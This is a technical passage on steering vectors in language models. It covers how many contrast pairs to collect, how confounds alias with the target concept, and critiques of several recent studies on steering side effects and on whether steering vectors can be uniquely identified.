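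Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a linear probe fitted by penalised logistic regression falls as $1/N$, provided that the probe converges to a limiting direction. They confirmed the rate on images, tables and text. The penalty, the solver and the scaling of the activations changed how large the variance was but not how fast it fell. A heavier penalty generally reduces the variance by limiting the probe's weight on directions in which the prompts hardly vary. In their comparison on tabular data, the difference of means was the most stable extractor for any given amount of computation.

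Their $N$ counts only the random examples on the negative side, while the positive examples stay fixed. With 50 positives and 300 negatives of equal variance, about 86% of the sampling variance in the difference of means comes from the positives, and redrawing the negatives does not measure it. The fixed anchor has a more severe version of this problem.

Some routines add the penalty to a sum over all prompts instead of an average. Doubling the dataset then halves the penalty's relative weight, so the probe's expected direction changes with $N$. Researchers studying convergence should hold the penalty per prompt constant.

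### Choosing the number of pairs from a pilot

For the difference of means, a small pilot is enough to plan the full dataset:

1. Write down the target and run the rank test on the planned design. If the target fails, add a new kind of prompt before adding more of the old ones.
2. Write about 40 pairs, with the cells in the same proportions as in the final dataset.
3. Split them into halves of 20 and compute the cosine similarity at the layer to be steered. Every half should contain all the cells of a crossed design, such as affirmative and negated statements. But each template, author or speaker should fall entirely in one half, because these stand for a larger population. Average the similarity over many such splits to get $u$.
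4. Compute $c = k(1/u - 1)$. Here $k$ is 20, or the number of templates per half if differences between templates dominate.
5. Choose the wanted cosine similarity $r$ to the expectation, and solve $r = 1/\sqrt{1 + c/N}$ for the number of pairs:

$$N = \frac{c\,r^2}{1 - r^2}.$$

6. Repeat the split on the full dataset, and write more pairs if the agreement is lower than $c$ predicted.

| Agreement in the pilot, $u$ | $c$ | Pairs for $r = 0.95$ | Pairs for $r = 0.98$ |
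|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 3.8 | 35 | 92 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 185 | 485 |
| 0.34 | 39 | 359 | 941 |

The first row roughly corresponds to Henry's seven typical models, and the last to gemma-2-2b. Henry sets a stricter standard, a similarity of 0.95 between two independent estimates, which requires $19c$ pairs instead of about $9c$. For the slowest concepts in gemma-2-2b, that meant between 1,272 and 1,486 pairs.

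To estimate $c$ without splits, the researcher can subtract $\operatorname{tr} C/N$ from the squared length of the pilot's mean, then divide the pilot's total variance by the result. Noise lengthens the mean, so without the subtraction the estimate is too low. With 40 pairs and a true value of 39, it would be about 20, and the researcher would plan half as many pairs as needed.

Even a careful pilot gives only a rough estimate of $c$. For gemma-2-2b, the split-half result implies a $c$ of about 39, a curve fitted to a larger pool of pairs gave a median of 49, and an independent pilot gave 81. Planning for twice the computed number of pairs is sensible when the prompts are easy to write.

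## Testing whether the recovered direction is the intended one

With enough pairs, a researcher can estimate a direction precisely, but it may not be the intended one. It makes sense to start with checks that need only the prompts, then run those that need new activations, and leave steering tests for last because they require generated text and someone to score it.

### Checks on the pairs

The first check is a table of nuisance properties. Suppose that 100 formality pairs have these:

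| Property | Formal prompts | Informal prompts | Imbalance | Variance of the change within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a capital | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Is a question | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.42 |
| Mentions money | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Here capital letters shift the difference of means, questions affect only $C$ and therefore PCA, and mentions of money affect neither. If any imbalance is 1, the researcher needs new prompts before going further.

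The table should also have a row for what the model does next, such as refusing or answering "yes", because the activation at the end of a prompt partly reflects the answer the model is about to give. Researchers can easily forget this row because they don't write the answer themselves.

The next test is to re-pair the same texts. This should leave the difference of means unchanged, so any change reveals a bookkeeping error, such as a text without a partner. An unchanged difference is not evidence for or against confounding. With uncentred PCA, a stable direction suggests that the mean shift dominates, while a large rotation means that the result depends on what the partners share. Re-pairing also affects how well individual differences agree with their mean, which Braun uses to predict how well a vector will steer. In the earlier example with $\mu = (3, 0)$, shuffling lowers the typical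 cosine similarity from about 0.80 to 0.59. Low agreement can therefore come from poor matching, even when the mean vector is fine.

For a fixed anchor, the researcher should then replace the anchor, the template and the baseline words together, since vectors that share an anchor look alike regardless of the anchor's content. For matched pairs, the equivalent test is to estimate the direction separately for each template or subject area. If the directions differ, either the concept's effect varies with context or each template has its own confound. Sood proposes grading the outcome as a clean subspace, a noisy subspace or no subspace. If there is no subspace, the researcher should not claim to have isolated the concept. The grades are qualitative, but the procedure is useful because it can end in rejection.

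### Prompts from the missing cells

Testing a steering vector on new prompts built like the original contrast pairs can't reveal aliasing, because the concept and the nuisance factor still vary together. The test needs prompts in which one is present without the other.

Take the vector from capitalised formal prompts and uncapitalised informal ones, $v = b_c + b_f$, and score each activation by its dot product with $v$. The expected gap between the two original kinds of prompt is $\|v\|^2$. For formal prompts without a capital and informal ones with a capital, it is

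$$v^\top(b_c - b_f) = \|b_c\|^2 - \|b_f\|^2.$$

With the additive effects used earlier, $b_c = (1.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$ for formality and $b_f = (0,\ 0,\ -1.5)$ for the capital letter, the gap falls from 6.25 to 0.25. If the researcher scores the activations with the true formality direction instead, it falls only from 3.25 to 1.75. A positive gap in the new cells doesn't show that the recovered vector is the formality direction, because the gap is positive whenever the formality effect is longer than the capital-letter effect.

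### A repair that broke what already worked

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on steered models. The models read a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis ("entailment") or rules it out ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, answered "entailment" almost every time:

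| Premise | Hypothesis | Label in the dataset | Accuracy on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob | Bob is a friend of Alice | entailment | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Charlie | Alice is taller than Charlie | entailment | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob | Alice is married to Alice | contradiction | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob, Bob is next to Charlie | Alice is next to Charlie | contradiction | 0% |

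(The last label is doubtful, since three people at a round table all sit next to one another.)

To repair the failure, Yuan and Vlachos took the mean activation of 100 correct answers at layer 13 of 16 and subtracted the mean for 100 wrong ones. They scaled the result to length 1 and added it with a strength of 1.5. They applied this vector only to the two failing rules, and accuracy on both rose to 100%. The other rules were unaffected, but only because the vector was never applied to them.

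They then applied it to 500 items from the two entailment rules. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model called 298 of the 500 items contradictions. Accuracy with a vector from PCA was similar, at 44.2%. They repeated the test on MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences, using items on which the model had been at least 95% accurate. Accuracy fell to 35.4%.

All 200 prompts used to compute the vector had "contradiction" as the right answer, so the model was correct exactly when it said "contradiction". Correctness and output label were therefore fully aliased, and only the sum of their effects could be estimated. This aliasing alone is enough to explain why a second extractor also failed. Yuan and Vlachos take the PCA result as evidence that late-layer activations are compressed along the label axis, which may also be true.

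The prompt was a third aliased factor. The correct answers came from few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, while the wrong ones came from the ordinary prompt. The vector therefore also contains the effect of including examples in the prompt.

### How good is the evidence for a label bias?

The most direct evidence comes from steering the model's reasoning and its label separately. The model writes its reasoning before giving a label. Steering only the label token restored full accuracy on the failing rules, while steering only the reasoning restored none of the lost accuracy.

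Yuan and Vlachos also compared the vector with a logit bias, a constant added to the output scores of the two labels. On three other reasoning tests with 100 questions each, the two interventions gave identical accuracies, but only because both made the model answer "contradiction" to every question. On a test about family relations, steering changed every answer, yet accuracy stayed at 50%. Researchers should therefore count how often the model gives each label as well as measure its accuracy.

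Another control, in which Yuan and Vlachos assigned the success and failure labels at random, is harder to interpret. The resulting vector still turned every "entailment" into "contradiction". They attribute this to the confound, but random labels ought to break the confound. A more likely cause is that the vector was rescaled to length 1. If 200 activations, half from each output label, are split at random into two groups of 100, each output label's share typically differs between the groups by about 7 percentage points. If the output label accounts for most of the variance, the small difference between the group means points mostly along it, and rescaling restores its full strength. The sign would be random, so about half of such shuffles should push towards "entailment" instead. Comparing the lengths of the real and shuffled vectors before rescaling would reveal this problem.

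It is less clear whether a smaller multiple of the vector would have worked. Near the output, adding a fixed vector lowers the score of "entailment" relative to "contradiction" by roughly the same amount $\delta$ on every item. This corrects the answer on a contradiction item if the model preferred "entailment" by less than $\delta$, and keeps the answer correct on an entailment item if the model preferred "entailment" by more than $\delta$. If that preference is weaker on every contradiction item than on any entailment item, some $\delta$ makes all the answers correct, but a plain logit bias would too.

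The published sweep over strengths doesn't settle this. Yuan and Vlachos write that strengths up to 0.5 were too weak to recover the failing rules and that no strength restored them without damage elsewhere. But their table lists perfect accuracy at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and a collapse at 1.5. They explain in an appendix that the perfect scores are for contradictions, but the baseline in the same column matches the accuracy on all items. Testing their claim requires the accuracy on the entailment rules, which the table doesn't list separately.

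Yuan and Vlachos propose cross-rule transfer as a standard test. The researcher finds related tasks on which the model is at least 95% accurate, steers on all of them, and counts the wrong answers that match the steered label. Yuan and Vlachos would classify a vector that keeps accuracy above 95% as a genuine repair. This criterion seems too lenient, because a vector too weak to have any effect also passes. The audit should also require the vector to succeed on the failing task at the same strength.

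### Was a balanced subtraction possible?

One remedy that Yuan and Vlachos suggest, without reporting a test of it, is to balance the successes and failures by class. This requires correct and incorrect answers for both kinds of item. The accuracies they report for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct imply roughly these counts in two runs of different sizes:

| Right answer | Model's answer | 16,384 items | 65,536 items |
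|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | correct | 11,396 | 34,480 |
| Entailment | wrong | 31 | 40 |
| Contradiction | correct | 0 | 1 |
| Contradiction | wrong | 4,957 | 31,010 |

In the smaller run, a balanced subtraction was impossible because one cell was empty. In the larger run, one cell had only a single activation, so by the variance formula for crossed designs, the estimate would have had about 26 times the variance of one with 100 prompts in every cell. The 100 few-shot successes could supply the missing activations, but only if the other three cells also used few-shot prompts.

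Qwen-3.5-9B, another of the 18 models in the study, would have made this test easier. In the larger run, it got 95.4% of entailments and 0.37% of contradictions right. That gives about 115 correct contradictions and up to 1,600 wrong entailments, enough for a balanced subtraction. The model also just meets the 95% threshold for the transfer audit.

It is uncertain whether the balanced vector would be useful. The right answer can be coded as $t = \pm1$ and the model's answer as $o = \pm1$. The model is correct when the two agree, so correctness is the interaction $t \cdot o$. Balancing cancels the main effects of $t$ and $o$ and leaves the direction from incorrect to correct answers. Adding that direction might make the model's state resemble its state when it answers correctly, without making its answer correct.

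The existing data also allow a comparison between contradictions and entailments that both received the answer "entailment". Both groups are large, and the output label cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference would show whether the model distinguishes the two kinds of item at all. Name repetition is still a confound, because it occurs in contradictions such as "Alice is married to Alice" but not in the entailment items.

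### Effects on other concepts

A vector can pass all these tests and still change behaviours other than the intended one. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) measured how steering each of many behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each vector was the mean difference over about 50 pairs, and a separate language model scored the generated text, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

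They used a screen with two parts to decide which test prompts to admit:

- The construct check asks whether steering a behaviour changes that behaviour's own score on these prompts.
- The discriminant check asks whether this change is at least 1.5 times the largest change in any other behaviour.

Researchers can apply the same screen to vectors. If a formality vector raises formality by 0.9 points and the next largest change is a 0.5-point rise in politeness, the ratio is 1.8 and the vector passes. If politeness rises by 0.7 points instead, the ratio is 1.3 and the vector fails. The threshold is a convention, and the screen can detect only the side effects that researchers score.

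Ong and colleagues applied a separate rule to the vectors themselves: steering had to change the behaviour's own score significantly in the right direction on at least one of six types of prompt, and not significantly in the wrong direction on any. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 behaviours passed, depending on the model. For these vectors, between a third and a half of the possible side effects were statistically significant, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points, so vectors that affect only the intended behaviour are evidently rare. In a small control, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

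Comparing the vectors' directions is a poor substitute for this test. Cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. It is also symmetric, so it can't show how side effects differ depending on which of two vectors is applied. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while the vector for disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

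A side effect doesn't prove that the pairs were confounded. A formality vector may lengthen the output because the formal prompts were longer, or because the model writes more when it is formal. The researcher can remove the imbalance in prompt length by regression and steer again. If the output still gets longer, that imbalance is not the cause.

This ambiguity affects the main pattern that Ong and colleagues found. A single axis, from elaborate to terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects. They show that the judge's preference for long answers does not fully explain this axis, but the contrast pairs may have shared an imbalance in how much text they asked for. Balancing the amount of text requested across the pairs would test this explanation. Some caution about the judge's scores is also warranted, because when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without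 seeing those scores, only four behaviours met the team's preset standard for agreement.

### What successful steering proves

Suppose that the vector steers well and has few side effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this still doesn't single out one direction. For small changes, the effect of a vector $v$ on the output scores for prompt $x$ is approximately

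$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J(x)\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength and the matrix $J(x)$ describes how the later layers turn a change in the activation into a change in the scores. If some vector $u$ satisfies $J(x)\,u = 0$, then

$$J(x)(v + u) = J(x)\,v,$$

so $v$ and $v + u$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $u$ will do, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a direction that has no effect on the model's output for any prompt. There may be no direction with exactly zero effect, because the model has far more output scores than an activation has numbers, and the residual stream carries each activation forward to the output by addition. Directions with very small effects are more plausible, and they would make many vectors almost interchangeable.

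Different vectors can steer identically even when the contrast pairs are well designed. Suppose that the later layers of the invented model ignore the second number in the activation. Then $(1.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$ and $(1.5,\ 7,\ -0.5)$ have the same effect. The researcher can still estimate the formality direction by reading the activations, because contrast pairs from three cells show that formality shifts the second number by 0. If the design has only capitalised formal prompts and uncapitalised informal ones, the problem is in the activations themselves, because the pairs give $(1.5,\ 0,\ -2.0)$ however the later layers work.

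The two problems also need different remedies, because new kinds of prompt can separate aliased effects but can't single out one direction among several that have the same effects. This ambiguity hardly matters for steering alone. It matters when a researcher monitors formality by projecting activations onto the vector, because a component that has no effect on the later layers can still vary between prompts and add noise to the projection.

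### The evidence for equivalent vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath support the argument with experiments on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the main experiment, they add a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector and find that the generated text scores similarly on traits such as formality. The added vector has length 1, while the steering vector keeps its natural length. If that length is 10, the original and perturbed vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.995, so similar scores are to be expected.

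A comparison between two steered versions also needs an unsteered one, because the two will look equivalent if neither vector changes the score. The differences were also not always small, reaching about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers, but a higher variance should make a difference measured in standard deviations smaller.

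They also tried perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector and measured the change in the output scores directly. These are some of the results:

| Model and trait | Change from steering | Further change from the perpendicular vector | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 0.71 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 0.47 |
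| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 0.68 |

If most directions had little effect on the later layers, the third column would be close to zero. In Qwen, the perpendicular vector changed the output about as much as steering did.

The ratio in the last column divides the further change by the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on this ratio and take values below 1 as a sign of equivalence. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to $v$, so the replacement moves the activation by about $\sqrt{2}\,\|v\|$, while the perpendicular vector moves it by $\|v\|$. If every direction mattered equally, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The five values for Qwen are close to this value, between 0.67 and 0.73.

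Their estimate of the ignored space has a similar problem. They recorded activations for 200 prompts and counted the directions with noticeable variance, which gave about 60 of 4,096 in Llama. Activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so nearly all of the space would look unused in any model of this size. Pushing along a direction in which ordinary activations don't vary may also have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown the two spaces to be the same.

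Finally, they count vectors from the difference of means and PCA as equivalent, although the cosine similarities between the two range from −0.54 to 0.32. Suppose that two vectors of length 1 have a similarity of −0.54 and truly have the same effect. Then their difference must lie in the ignored space. Writing $v = \tfrac12(v + w) + \tfrac12(v - w)$, the ignored half has a squared length of

$$\frac{2 - 2 \times (-0.54)}{4} = 0.77,$$

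so the later layers would ignore at least 77% of the squared length of each vector. The table above makes that hard to believe. It seems more likely that the trait scores were too coarse to tell the vectors apart.

These objections don't rule out the weaker claim that vectors with different effects on the output can have similar average scores on a trait, but the evidence for it comes from only two fairly small models.

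### Seven prompt formats

Braun's comparison of prompt formats is better evidence for this weaker claim. The seven formats differ in whether the prompt ends in an answer, whether it includes an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it includes five worked examples. For each of 36 datasets, Braun computed one vector per format and tested them all on the same kind of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well on average, and for many pairs of formats the correlation between their results across datasets was above 0.8.

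The results for individual prompts were less similar. Some pairs of formats had correlations close to zero, and the format with only worked examples was often negatively correlated with the others. So these vectors are not equivalent in Venkatesh and Kurapath's sense, which requires the same effect on every prompt. Researchers testing whether two vectors do the same thing should compare their effects prompt by prompt.

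Braun suggests that the vectors are different linear approximations to one non-linear representation. They may also differ because each format has its own confound. Suppose that format $k$ gives $v_k = b_c + q_k$, where each $q_k$ is $r$ times as long as $b_c$ and perpendicular both to $b_c$ and to the other $q_k$. Two formats then have a cosine similarity of $1/(1 + r^2)$. The highest similarity between two formats, 0.86, corresponds to an $r$ of only 0.4, but the lowest, 0.07, corresponds to 3.6. When $r$ is 3.6, a single vector has a cosine similarity of 0.26 to $b_c$, and the average of all seven has 0.59.

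If this explanation is right, averaging over formats would therefore help, and testing the average on held-out formats is an easy way to check. The lowest similarities, however, probably come from differences in where the activation is recorded. Some formats use the activation at the answer and others use the one just before it, and the behaviour may not have the same direction at both tokens.
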